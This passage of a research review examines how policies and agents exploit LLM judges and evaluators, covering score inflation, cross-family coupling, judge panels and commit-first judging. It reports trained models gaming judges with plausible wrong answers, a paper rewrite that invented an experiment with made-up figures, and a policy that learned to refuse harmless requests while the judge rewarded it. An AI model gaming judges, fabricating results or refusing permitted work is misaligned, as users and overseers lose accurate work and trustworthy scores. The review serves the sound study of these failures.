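In a comparison condition, the agent received a fixed instruction to review its own work in each round. Those papers improved much less, and Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to the reviewer's feedback. But only the system's own reviewer scored the comparison papers, so some of the difference may be score inflation. Scoring both groups with Stanford Reviewer would have shown whether the difference remained.

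Part of the gain was probably real, because the agent did new work. By the paper's count, the agent resolved 128 of 150 complaints about execution, such as missing comparisons or weak evidence, but only 2 of 18 about novelty or significance. If rewording alone were enough to resolve complaints, more of those about novelty would probably have disappeared too.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested what rewriting a paper can achieve without new experiments. They gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. They used 60 ICLR submissions and four versions of the prompt, one of which explicitly asked for wording that would bias an AI reviewer. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the rewritten papers.

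A single rewrite raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and more papers gained points than lost them with every reviewer. The rewrites used many more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". Baumann and colleagues also read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one rewrite contained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another added a theorem without a proof. These five were among the biggest gainers, so they may not be typical.

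Baumann and colleagues do not say explicitly which models wrote the reviews used for the rewrites, so it is unclear whether the Claude scores are evidence of coupling. If GPT models wrote them, rewriting a paper to address one family's reviews also raised its score from another family's reviewer. If Claude wrote the reviews for the versions it later scored, the result shows only that rewriting a paper to address Claude's criticisms can raise Claude's scores.

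After rewriting by GPT models, scores rose more with GPT reviewers than with Claude, which Baumann and colleagues see as consistent with self-preference. It is equally plausible that Claude responds less to any rewriting. Having Claude do the rewriting would distinguish the two explanations, because under self-preference the scores Claude gives should then rise more than those GPT gives.

The same study provides a rough test of whether AI reviewers from different families share judgments that people don't. On the 60 papers, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.49 with Claude's. With an individual human reviewer's scores, GPT-5.1's correlated at 0.26 and Claude's at 0.12, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.14. Suppose that all these reviewers had nothing in common except some ability to recognise the quality that human reviewers see. The correlation between GPT-5.1 and Claude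 should then be about

$$\frac{0.26 \times 0.12}{0.14} \approx 0.22.$$

The measured figure is more than twice as high. The excess may come from errors the two models share, which would make it easier for one rewrite to raise both models' scores, or from real quality that human reviewers overlook. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 60 papers, and Claude's correlation with the human scores is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

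## Models trained against a judge

A model trained on a judge's scores carries its adaptations into everything it writes afterwards, unlike an agent that revises a draft. Training can also apply far more optimisation pressure than choosing among a few drafts. Best-of-16 selection moves a model's outputs by a KL divergence of about 1.8. In two of the settings in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the trained models had moved by 5 to 16 by the time they were clearly fooling their judges. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because training may also change outputs in ways that don't affect the score, but the difference is large.

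Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. An evaluator from another model family would catch any tricks the policy learns that work only on its own judge and related models. Some tricks are limited to one judge, but others fool models from several developers, so an evaluator from another family may miss them.

### A judge that learned the evaluator's reasoning

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used judges and an evaluator from different developers, but trained the judges to reproduce the evaluator's scores. The evaluator, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The judges trained on those scores were Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then supplied the reward for training three policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3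 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. At different stages of this training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The design follows Gao and colleagues' but uses LLM judges instead of reward models.

Some of the Qwen3 judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most policies trained against them eventually reached the maximum score of 9, but the exploits these policies learned didn't work on gpt-oss-120b, whose scores for the same policies rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original model.

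Other judges reasoned before scoring. They first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning for each score, then improved through reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the 4B and 8B judges came close to the maximum score from their own judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read roughly 100 answers from the Llama policy and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that presented the refusal as correct. They rewrote the evaluator's prompt several times to warn against such answers, but the evaluator still accepted them.

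Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings, but refusing to write a harmless essay is plainly worse than writing one. This means the benchmark score rose while quality collapsed.

The exploit also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's. On the creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a Qwen3 judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. The Qwen policies didn't reach the same level.

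GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. Arena-Hard also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to track. They report no scores from another developer's evaluator, so their results can't show whether the exploit works mainly on OpenAI's models or on LLM judges generally. Re-scoring the same answers with Gemini and Claude would help to settle this.

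The judges' training may help explain why one group's exploits carried over and the other's didn't. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the resulting policies late in training.

| Qwen3 judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Evaluator's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
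| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, own reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, own reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on ordinary answers evidently doesn't predict whether an exploit will also work on the evaluator. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to high evaluator scores. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the policies trained against it.

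Liu and colleagues also used a Qwen3 4B judge with no extra training. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but the evaluator's scores rose only a little. Without the extra training, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b showed little sign of coupling. The coupling seems to have come from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and learning only the evaluator's scores wasn't enough to produce it.

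Another possible explanation is that imitating the reasoning may have made the judges harder to fool, so the policies kept searching until they found a trick that works on most LLM judges. Judges that imitated much shorter reasoning, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982, were easier to exploit, but gpt-oss-120b rejected those exploits. This result fits both explanations. To test which is right, someone could train a Qwen3 judge on the reasoning of an equally strong model from another developer and check whether the resulting exploits still fool gpt-oss-120b.

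*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which trains models on open-ended tasks with rubrics, compared several training judges while keeping gpt-oss-120b as the evaluator. Training against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is in the evaluator's family, raised the score from 7.2 to 17.2, and training against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge raised it to 17.9. These results show no sign of the family advantage that would be expected if a shared developer were enough to produce strong coupling, although the gpt-oss-20b run was shorter, at 140 steps against 200. The comparison had no outside measure of quality, so the scores also can't show how much of either gain was real.

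*Autorubric* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as both training judge and evaluator and reported a gain of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4-mini as the evaluator, the gain was 0.023, which was not statistically significant. *Autorubric* cautions that this comparison can't isolate the effect of using the same model for training and evaluation, because GPT-5.4-mini scored newly generated answers. The trained model averaged 0.795 under both evaluators, so the gains differ only because the original model's average scores differed.

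### Training on a model's own verdicts

School mathematics questions have known answers, so inflation can be measured more directly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 4B write four answers to each training question and judge them itself without an answer key. Where it accepted one answer and rejected another, training made answers like the accepted one more likely. After two rounds of training, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers to 1,319 test questions. Neither the judge nor the training had used those correct answers.

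The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy fell slightly, from 20.9% to 20.2%. In effect, the policy learned to write wrong answers that looked right. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, and they contained arithmetic mistakes in otherwise clean solutions.

The size of the gap follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false positive rate and $u$ the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share $a(1-u)+(1-a)f$ of all answers, so

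$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - au \le 1-a.$$

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because only wrong answers can inflate the pass rate. With accuracy at 20.2%, the limit was 79.8 percentage points, and the measured gap was 73.5.

Zhou deliberately created that near-worst case by preventing the policy from reasoning step by step. When the policy could reason, it started at 83.6% accuracy and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, where it started at 89.3%, training produced no inflation. Accuracy can also be low without that restriction. Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning normally, solved only 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and its own pass rate was 27.5 points too high even before training. An agent working on tasks it usually fails would have similar room for inflation.

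Zhou also repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The gap then changed by less than one point, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from the training method. Even with this perfect reward, accuracy rose by only about three points in two rounds, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is less informative than it looks.

### How well the wrong answers fooled other judges

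Zhou then had other models judge the policy's answers from before and after training. None of these models was used in the training, so this resembles re-scoring an agent's work with a different benchmark evaluator. The first three columns of figures in the table come from the run with the mildest effect of the three, and the rest are calculated from Zhou's figures. The fooled share is the rise as a percentage of the wrong answers that the judge originally rejected.

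| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Rise in points | Fooled share | Implied rise in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 73% | 20 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 60% | 19 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 46% | 15 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 65% | 12 points |
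| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 17% | 5 points |

False positives rose by 20 to 26 points with the Qwen judges, 15 with Google's Gemma and 9 with Meta's Llama. The last column estimates how much the policy's score would have risen on a benchmark that used each judge, based on that judge's verdicts on correct and wrong answers. Accuracy did not improve, so the whole rise is inflation. If the benchmark had used the 14B Qwen model instead of the training judge, inflation would have been about a quarter lower. It would have been 40% lower with Gemma and three-quarters lower with Llama.

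Changing families clearly helped here, but the comparison partly reflects how many wrong answers each judge accepted before training. Gemma already accepted 76% of them, so its false positive rate could rise by at most 24 points. It rose by 65% of that maximum, a larger share than for either of the larger Qwen judges. By that measure, a Gemma evaluator was no safer than a larger model from the training judge's own family. Llama did best on every measure, although the share of correct answers it accepted fell from about 75% before training to 65% afterwards.

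In the reverse experiment, exploits that worked on a Gemma judge worked about as well on a Qwen judge. Zhou trained Gemma 3 12B on its own verdicts five times. In three of the runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points without any gain in accuracy, and Gemma's false positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Zhou checked two of these runs with Qwen3 4B, which was not trained in the experiment, and its false positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64%. These increases of 27 and 29 points were at least as large as Gemma's. In a run where Gemma's own scores showed no inflation, Qwen's false positive rate stayed about the same. Llama's resistance to exploits in the earlier experiment may therefore have more to do with that particular model than with its coming from a different family than Qwen.

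A panel of judges from different families is an obvious defence. Zhou tested one that accepted an answer only if Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all did. In the run shown in the table, the panel accepted 43.8% of the wrong answers before training and 55.2% afterwards. Llama alone accepted 56.8% after training, so the other two judges rejected almost none of the wrong answers that Llama accepted. Over the three runs, the panel's average acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 43.6% to 65.1%.

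Shared errors explain only part of this. If the judges' verdicts on individual answers had been independent after training, the three would still have unanimously accepted about 47% of the wrong answers, because each had become more lenient. Training on one judge raised the false positive rates of all three, which is the more important problem. Zhou's explanation is that judges that only look at an answer all respond to how plausible it seems. If they do, training that makes wrong answers more plausible will lead every judge to accept more of them, and no voting rule in which more votes in favour make acceptance more likely can fix that.

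Training against the panel didn't help either. When Zhou used the panel's joint verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a Qwen3 14B judge outside the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%, though that judge shares a family with one of the panel's members. Zhou also trained the Qwen policy against Llama alone, leaving a 40-point gap between pass rate and accuracy. Llama had accepted nearly half of the wrong answers before training, so exploitation can explain only part of that gap.

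### Making the judge answer first

These judges could have solved most of the problems they marked. Qwen3 4B gets 93% of them right when it reasons for itself, but the candidate's answer seems to have swayed it. Zhou first told the judge to recompute the solution and reject anything uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. *Commit-first judging* cut that rate to 1.2% by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before using the candidate's, and then to accept only a match.

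The 1.2% comes from only 128 problems and probably represents a single wrong answer. But when Zhou hid the candidate's answer completely and used the full test set, the rate was again about 1%. A Llama judge also improved, to 3.5%.

A judge that reaches its answer independently of the candidate can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which is about 7% here. The judge told to recompute had a false positive rate of 71.9%, so it can't have been working independently.

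A judge that solves each problem without seeing the candidate answer can also supply the training reward. In three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the policy's accuracy hardly changed. The method needs problems with checkable answers and a judge able to solve them, and the judge will still accept a wrong answer that matches its own (*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, 2026).

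### When exploitation starts

A judge can have a serious flaw that a policy never finds. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to produce a bad answer and receive a high score for it before training can make that kind of answer more common. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* turns this into a prediction. If the policy writes 256 answers per training step, a share $p$ of them follow some worthless pattern, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of those, then the pattern earns

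$$256\,p f$$

rewards per step. The study calls this the pattern's exposure. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of about 2.6.

To test the prediction, the researchers mixed 14 known patterns into the fine-tuning data of a small Qwen2.5 policy in controlled amounts. They then trained it against seven judges, all of which had the correct answers. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's false positive rate alone predicted that pattern in only six. Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the time before exploitation began. Each pattern had usually earned a few hundred rewards by then.

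Difficulty mattered too, because exploitation occurred only on problems the policy usually got wrong. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces each according to how far its reward lies above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of answers, an accepted one receives a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The weight is 1.9 on hard problems, where the judges accepted about 20% of answers, and 0.7 on easy ones, where they accepted about 64%. Training reinforces a trick more strongly when it works on a hard problem, because it is often the only success in its group.

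The predictions come from one small policy with planted patterns. Without planting, the policy produced the patterns so rarely that it exploited nothing within 300 steps. Later in training, a pattern with lower exposure sometimes replaced the first one because the judge accepted it more often, so the initial measurements don't predict the whole run.

The same study suggests that whether a crude exploit works can depend on the individual model, even among close relatives. One judge accepted a particular worthless answer on 63% of problems, but the model it was fine-tuned from accepted it on only 13%. Qwen3.6 35B accepted the same answer on 85% of problems, while the later Qwen3.8 27B never did. The fluent wrong solutions in Zhou's experiments fooled a much wider range of judges, perhaps because they exploit a weakness that most judges without an answer key share.

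### Whether a better judge solves the problem

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy roughly as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when correct answers supplied the reward. It then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall, but they measured quality with a model instead of known answers. The policy exploited an even weaker judge faster. Kenton and colleagues argue that the problem is worst when the judge is weaker than the policy.

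Alternatively, the judge's own ability may matter more than its lead over the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tried to separate the two factors by training policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges of different sizes and families, in 12 combinations. In two pairs of combinations chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was hacked sooner, by a factor of 2.6 in one pair. That contradicts the idea that a larger lead protects a judge. But 12 combinations were too few to establish which factor determines how soon a judge is hacked, and the only judge smaller than its policy solved problems about as well as the policy did.

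The results were clearer for the extent of exploitation. The better a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, the smaller its fooled share after 100 steps (a rank correlation of −0.69). Within each family, the larger judge held up better, but size was a poor guide across families. When the 0.5B policy trained against judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fooled share levelled off at 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In Zhou's table, by contrast, Llama was harder to fool than Qwen, although the Qwen models there were judging answers tuned to a Qwen judge.

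A stronger judge also helped in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 7B policy to satisfy rubrics for open-ended medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b checking each requirement. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the requirements that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three of these models rejected.

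With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the policy climbed, while the outside models' scores improved much less and levelled off. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The true shares are probably higher, because a credit counted as wrong only if GPT-5.4 also rejected it. GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both training judges, and any mistake it shared with them would not be counted.

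The weaker judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger one, but the two made nearly the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting answers that met only part of a requirement or only discussed the right topic. Making fewer errors therefore doesn't make a judge's errors independent of another judge's. The shared rubric also linked the judges. Even after training with the stronger judge, models that scored answers against the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that judged without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

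Improving the inner judge may also make the remaining exploits harder for an evaluator to detect. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the exploits that barely fooled an outside Llama judge came from the weakest Qwen judge, which had 1.5B parameters. For exploits learned from the 3B and 7B judges, the fooled share was between 7% and 36%. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiments, tricks that fooled the non-reasoning judges failed on gpt-oss-120b, while those that fooled the better reasoning judges succeeded. One plausible reason is that a stronger judge rejects tricks that work only on weak models, so the policy has to find ones that also work on strong models.

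The evidence for this is still thin. The Llama comparison used a single outside judge, and the results for the 7B judge include some correct answers that the scoring software misread and marked wrong. If the pattern holds, a developer who improves the inner judge should expect less exploitation overall, but should put less trust in an evaluator that agrees with that judge.

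## What happens to the gains when the judge is changed

Developers who suspect metric coupling can change either the benchmark evaluator or the agent's inner judge. Re-scoring the finished outputs with a different evaluator takes fewer resources, but it only shows how another judge scores work that the agent has already tuned to its original inner judge. *Re-optimising* means running the agent again with a different inner judge, which can show whether that judge would have led to different work.

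If an agent mainly exploits its inner judge, its outputs should do better with that judge than with others. Two studies of prompt optimisation each tuned prompts with two different judges and then had both judges score the results. In each study, the prompts tuned with one of the judges scored higher on average with both judges.

### One prompt, tuned once with Claude and once with Grok

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, worked on a prompt for advice about ethical dilemmas, such as whether a small city should turn two blocks of a street into a pedestrian plaza. The prompt asks a model to name the people affected and state what is uncertain before it recommends anything. An inner judge reads each response and counts the distinct parties it names ($s$) and the uncertainties it states ($u$). The optimiser tries to reduce

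$$\ell=\max(0,\,4-s)+\max(0,\,2-u),$$

which is zero for any response with at least four parties and two uncertainties. After each batch of ten responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the counts, writes a diagnosis and rewrites the prompt.

Cooper and Velásquez ran this optimiser twice. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the responses in both runs. Haiku also judged them in the first run, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast judged them in the second. Four models then answered 100 dilemmas with each finished prompt, and both Haiku and Grok counted the parties in the same responses. The table gives the average counts.

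| Model that wrote the responses | Haiku-tuned prompt, counted by Haiku | Haiku-tuned prompt, counted by Grok | Grok-tuned prompt, counted by Haiku | Grok-tuned prompt, counted by Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.24 | 6.21 | 6.90 | 6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.22 | 5.42 | 6.57 | 6.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.61 | 6.04 | 7.82 | 8.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.92 | 6.41 | 7.15 | 6.64 |

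The Grok-tuned prompt gave the best result in every row with both judges, and all four models wrote shorter responses with it. On Haiku's own responses, Haiku counted 0.80 more parties than Grok did with the Haiku-tuned prompt, but only 0.46 more with the Grok-tuned one. Cooper and Velásquez conclude that when the inner judge comes from the writer's family, the optimiser learns that family's reading of the instructions as well as the instructions themselves. They recommend using an inner judge from another developer.

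The fall from 0.80 to 0.46 is weaker support for that advice than it seems, because Grok was also the judge that tuned the second prompt. If that prompt had come to exploit Grok, Grok's counts would have risen and the difference would have shrunk in the same way. Cooper and Velásquez acknowledge the overlap, which arose because Grok was the only judge on their panel from outside Anthropic and OpenAI. The difference also didn't shrink on Sonnet's responses, where it was 0.51 with both prompts.

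It is also unclear how much of the 0.80 comes from tuning, since Haiku may simply count more parties than Grok does in the same response. The responses that Grok and Sonnet wrote allow a rough check. With the original hand-written prompt, Haiku counted about 0.2 more parties in them than Grok did. The difference averaged 0.54 with the Haiku-tuned prompt and 0.15 with the Grok-tuned prompt. That suggests some fitting to Haiku, but the 0.2 figure compares Haiku's counts on 100 dilemmas with Grok's on only 30 of them.

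More basically, neither inner judge had much influence on the rewriting. The original prompt's average loss was only 0.1, a total shortfall of one party or one uncertainty across ten responses. In both runs, the loss reached zero after the first rewrite. A single later shortfall in the Grok run delayed the stopping point, so Sonnet rewrote that prompt seven times and the other four times. The final Grok-tuned prompt sets a minimum of six parties, and the Haiku-tuned one a minimum of five. That difference alone could explain most of the higher counts, and with one run per judge, it may have been chance.

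Nobody rated the advice, so the higher counts don't show that the Grok-tuned prompt gives better advice. Re-optimising also carries a practical risk that the models can change between runs. Cooper and Velásquez had found that half of GPT-5.4 nano's responses to a plain "think step by step" prompt stated no uncertainty. When they used the same prompt a day later on a smaller set of dilemmas, every response stated some uncertainty. They suspect that the provider had updated the model. A developer who changes the inner judge therefore needs to rerun the original configuration at the same time.

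### A lenient judge and a strict one

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions. The inner judge was either Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which marks leniently, or DeepSeek-V3, which is stricter. The optimiser rewrote the prompt over six rounds, using the judge's criticisms of weak answers. Both judges then marked answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows how many points each prompt gained over the benchmark's standard prompt, on a 100-point scale.

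| Model answering the questions | Qwen-tuned, marked by Qwen | DeepSeek-tuned, marked by Qwen | Qwen-tuned, marked by DeepSeek | DeepSeek-tuned, marked by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 2.31 | 7.17 | 3.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.21 | 3.92 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.20 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.74 | 5.77 | 12.06 | 5.97 |
| Average | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 4.2 |

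Elganayni and colleagues emphasise that prompts transferred better from the lenient judge to the strict one (gains of 3.50 to 12.06 points) than in the other direction (1.00 to 5.77). That comparison changes both the inner judge and the evaluator, so it mixes the quality of the prompts with how each judge uses its scale. With the evaluator held fixed, the Qwen-tuned prompts beat the DeepSeek-tuned ones by an average of 2.7 points when Qwen marked the answers and 2.4 when DeepSeek did.

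The two margins are nearly equal, so on average the prompts hardly benefited from having their own judge as the evaluator. The results vary a lot between models, though. With gpt-oss-120b, each prompt did best under the judge used to tune it. With Qwen3 235B, the Qwen-tuned prompt's margin was 1.0 point under Qwen and 6.1 under DeepSeek, which is the opposite of what coupling predicts. Each combination had only one optimisation run, and the large differences between models suggest that another set of runs could give quite a different average.

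Using one model in every role didn't produce an unusually large gain either. When Qwen3 32B wrote the answers, rewrote the prompt and did all the marking, its score rose by 4.20 points. Every other model's score rose by more than that when Qwen rewrote the prompt and did the marking.

Elganayni and colleagues attribute the advantage of the Qwen-tuned prompts to Qwen being a more lenient judge. DeepSeek mostly criticised answers for including things they shouldn't, and its prompts filled up with narrow prohibitions, such as one against straying into particular articles of the Swiss criminal code. Qwen mostly criticised omissions, which led to general outlines for legal analysis that suited many questions. The explanation is plausible, but the two judges also differ in developer and size, and comparing only two judges can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of strictness.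 A developer who replaces an inner judge with one from another model family may mostly be changing how harsh the feedback is.

The 12.06 in the table is also a reason for caution in comparing gains across judges. Qwen3 235B gained almost twice as much under DeepSeek as under Qwen, the judge used to tune its prompt. Under the two-judge model, this can't happen if both judges use the same scale, so DeepSeek probably spread these answers over a wider range of marks than Qwen did.

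The gains carried over to the second judge, but that doesn't establish that they were real. The researchers read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. Answers selected this way are weak evidence about typical ones. All ten new answers were also longer than the old ones. If both judges overvalue length, some of the gain would be inflation that appears under both.

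### A new inner judge with known answers as the grader

A change of inner judge is easier to interpret when the final grade doesn't come from a model. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser from Meta that compares prompts in pairs. A model answers the same question with each prompt, and an inner judge picks the better response without seeing the correct answer. The optimiser keeps the prompts that beat the most rivals and writes variations on the leader. The researchers then measured how often the winning prompt led to the right answer on 16 sets of multiple-choice reasoning problems.

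With Llama 3.3 70B as the inner judge, the optimiser had the highest accuracy on 13 of the 16 sets, compared with three other prompting methods and no special prompt. One exception was a set about geometric shapes, where the optimiser scored 59.8% and SPO, a rival that also tunes prompts with a judge, scored 65.0%. When two prompts led to different answers on those problems, Llama picked the right one only 59% of the time, barely better than chance. Choosing the final prompt by its accuracy on problems with known answers would have added about 11 points to the optimiser's score.

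The researchers then replaced Llama with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the inner judge. Claude picked the right answer 87% of the time, and the optimiser's prompts overtook SPO's. Coupling can't explain the improvement, because the grading used the correct answers. Changing the inner judge can evidently improve the work itself. But Claude was both a much stronger judge and from a different family, so we can't isolate the effect of family from this result.

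Changing the judge can fail to reveal inflation if the new judge also differs in strength. Suppose a developer replaces a weak inner judge from the evaluator's family with a strong one from another family, and the benchmark score stays the same. The new judge may have improved the agent's work while removing an equal amount of inflation, but someone looking only at the score would see no sign of either change.

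### Scoring the same outputs again

Wu and colleagues also tested their optimiser on open questions people had typed into a search engine. Llama 3.3 wrote the answers, chose between the prompts as inner judge and scored each final answer from 1 to 5. To check for circularity, they had four other models score the existing answers from ten of their own optimiser's prompts and ten of SPO's.

| Evaluator | Wu and colleagues' optimiser | SPO | Lead |
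|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, also the inner judge | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The lead remained with every evaluator and averaged 0.15 with the four outside ones. It was largest with one Claude model and smallest with the other, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of family here. The published margins on the averages are 0.06 to 0.08, so differences between leads of 0.09 and 0.20 may mean little.

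The check covers only the optimiser's lead over SPO, so it would miss any inflation that tuning added equally to both methods' scores. If tuning to a judge had added a spurious 0.10 to each, it would have cancelled out of the lead, whichever evaluator was used. Scoring answers from an untuned prompt as well would have shown how much of the gain from tuning survived the change of evaluator.

Two features of the study make serious inflation less likely. First, although Llama was both the agent's judge and the final evaluator, as evaluator it had a reference answer to compare with each response. Second, the researchers chose 20 questions on which Llama had scored the two methods' answers differently, and asked ten people which answer they preferred without telling them which method had produced each one. On average, 87% of the raters agreed with Llama. This is good evidence that Llama's scores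 reflected differences that mattered to people, although 20 questions are too few to estimate the size of the lead.

Sometimes the gap between systems grows when the evaluator changes. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) describes a memory system that stores what an assistant knows about a user as a small Python program. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers for all seven systems compared and judged them against known correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged all 7,700 answers again. On LOCOMO, a benchmark of long conversations, Li's system led a rival, MemMachine, by 6.1 points under Gemini and by 7.5 under Claude. Claude gave every system a lower score on that benchmark, but the ranking stayed the same.

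This is reassuring about the ranking but provides little evidence about coupling, because no system used an inner judge to improve its answers. Family preference was also unlikely to affect the ranking, since Gemini wrote every answer and an equal preference for all of them would cancel out. The developer may have used Gemini's scores to choose between designs, which would be a mild form of selection. Li reports Gemini's scores for several versions of the system on half of the LOCOMO conversations, where the final design scored 78.0% and a simpler one scored 75.7%. Claude's scores could have revealed errors in that choice that were peculiar to Gemini, but not errors that the two judges share.

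Li also tested the system on questions that required counting or averaging a user's records, using software instead of an LLM judge to compare each answer with the exact result. Li's system got 99% right and MemMachine 43%. Those questions suit a system that can run code, so the figures don't confirm the size of the lead on LOCOMO, but they do show a real advantage that an LLM judge's preferences can't explain.

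### A lead that shrank

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model offers useful help that the user hasn't asked for. In the hardest category, the user signals that the task is finished, and the model has to add something specific and helpful. For example, if the user mentions loading a car for an event, a good reply might suggest packing last whatever will be needed first. GPT-5.4 wrote the marking criteria and judged the replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first in this category.

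The researchers repeated the scoring on 50 conversations and seven models, first with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and then with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 still came first both times, but its lead over the runner-up fell from 25.5 points to 8.2 under Claude and 5.0 under Kimi. Changing the judge therefore removed about two-thirds of the lead in the first case and four-fifths in the second.

There was no inner judge here, so coupling can't be the cause. Family preference is an obvious candidate, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the same developer. GPT-5.4 could also simply be a stricter judge. If Claude and Kimi gave partial credit to replies that GPT-5.4 failed, the weaker models would have caught up even if GPT-5.4 hadn't favoured any model. Separating these explanations would require human scores for each model's replies.

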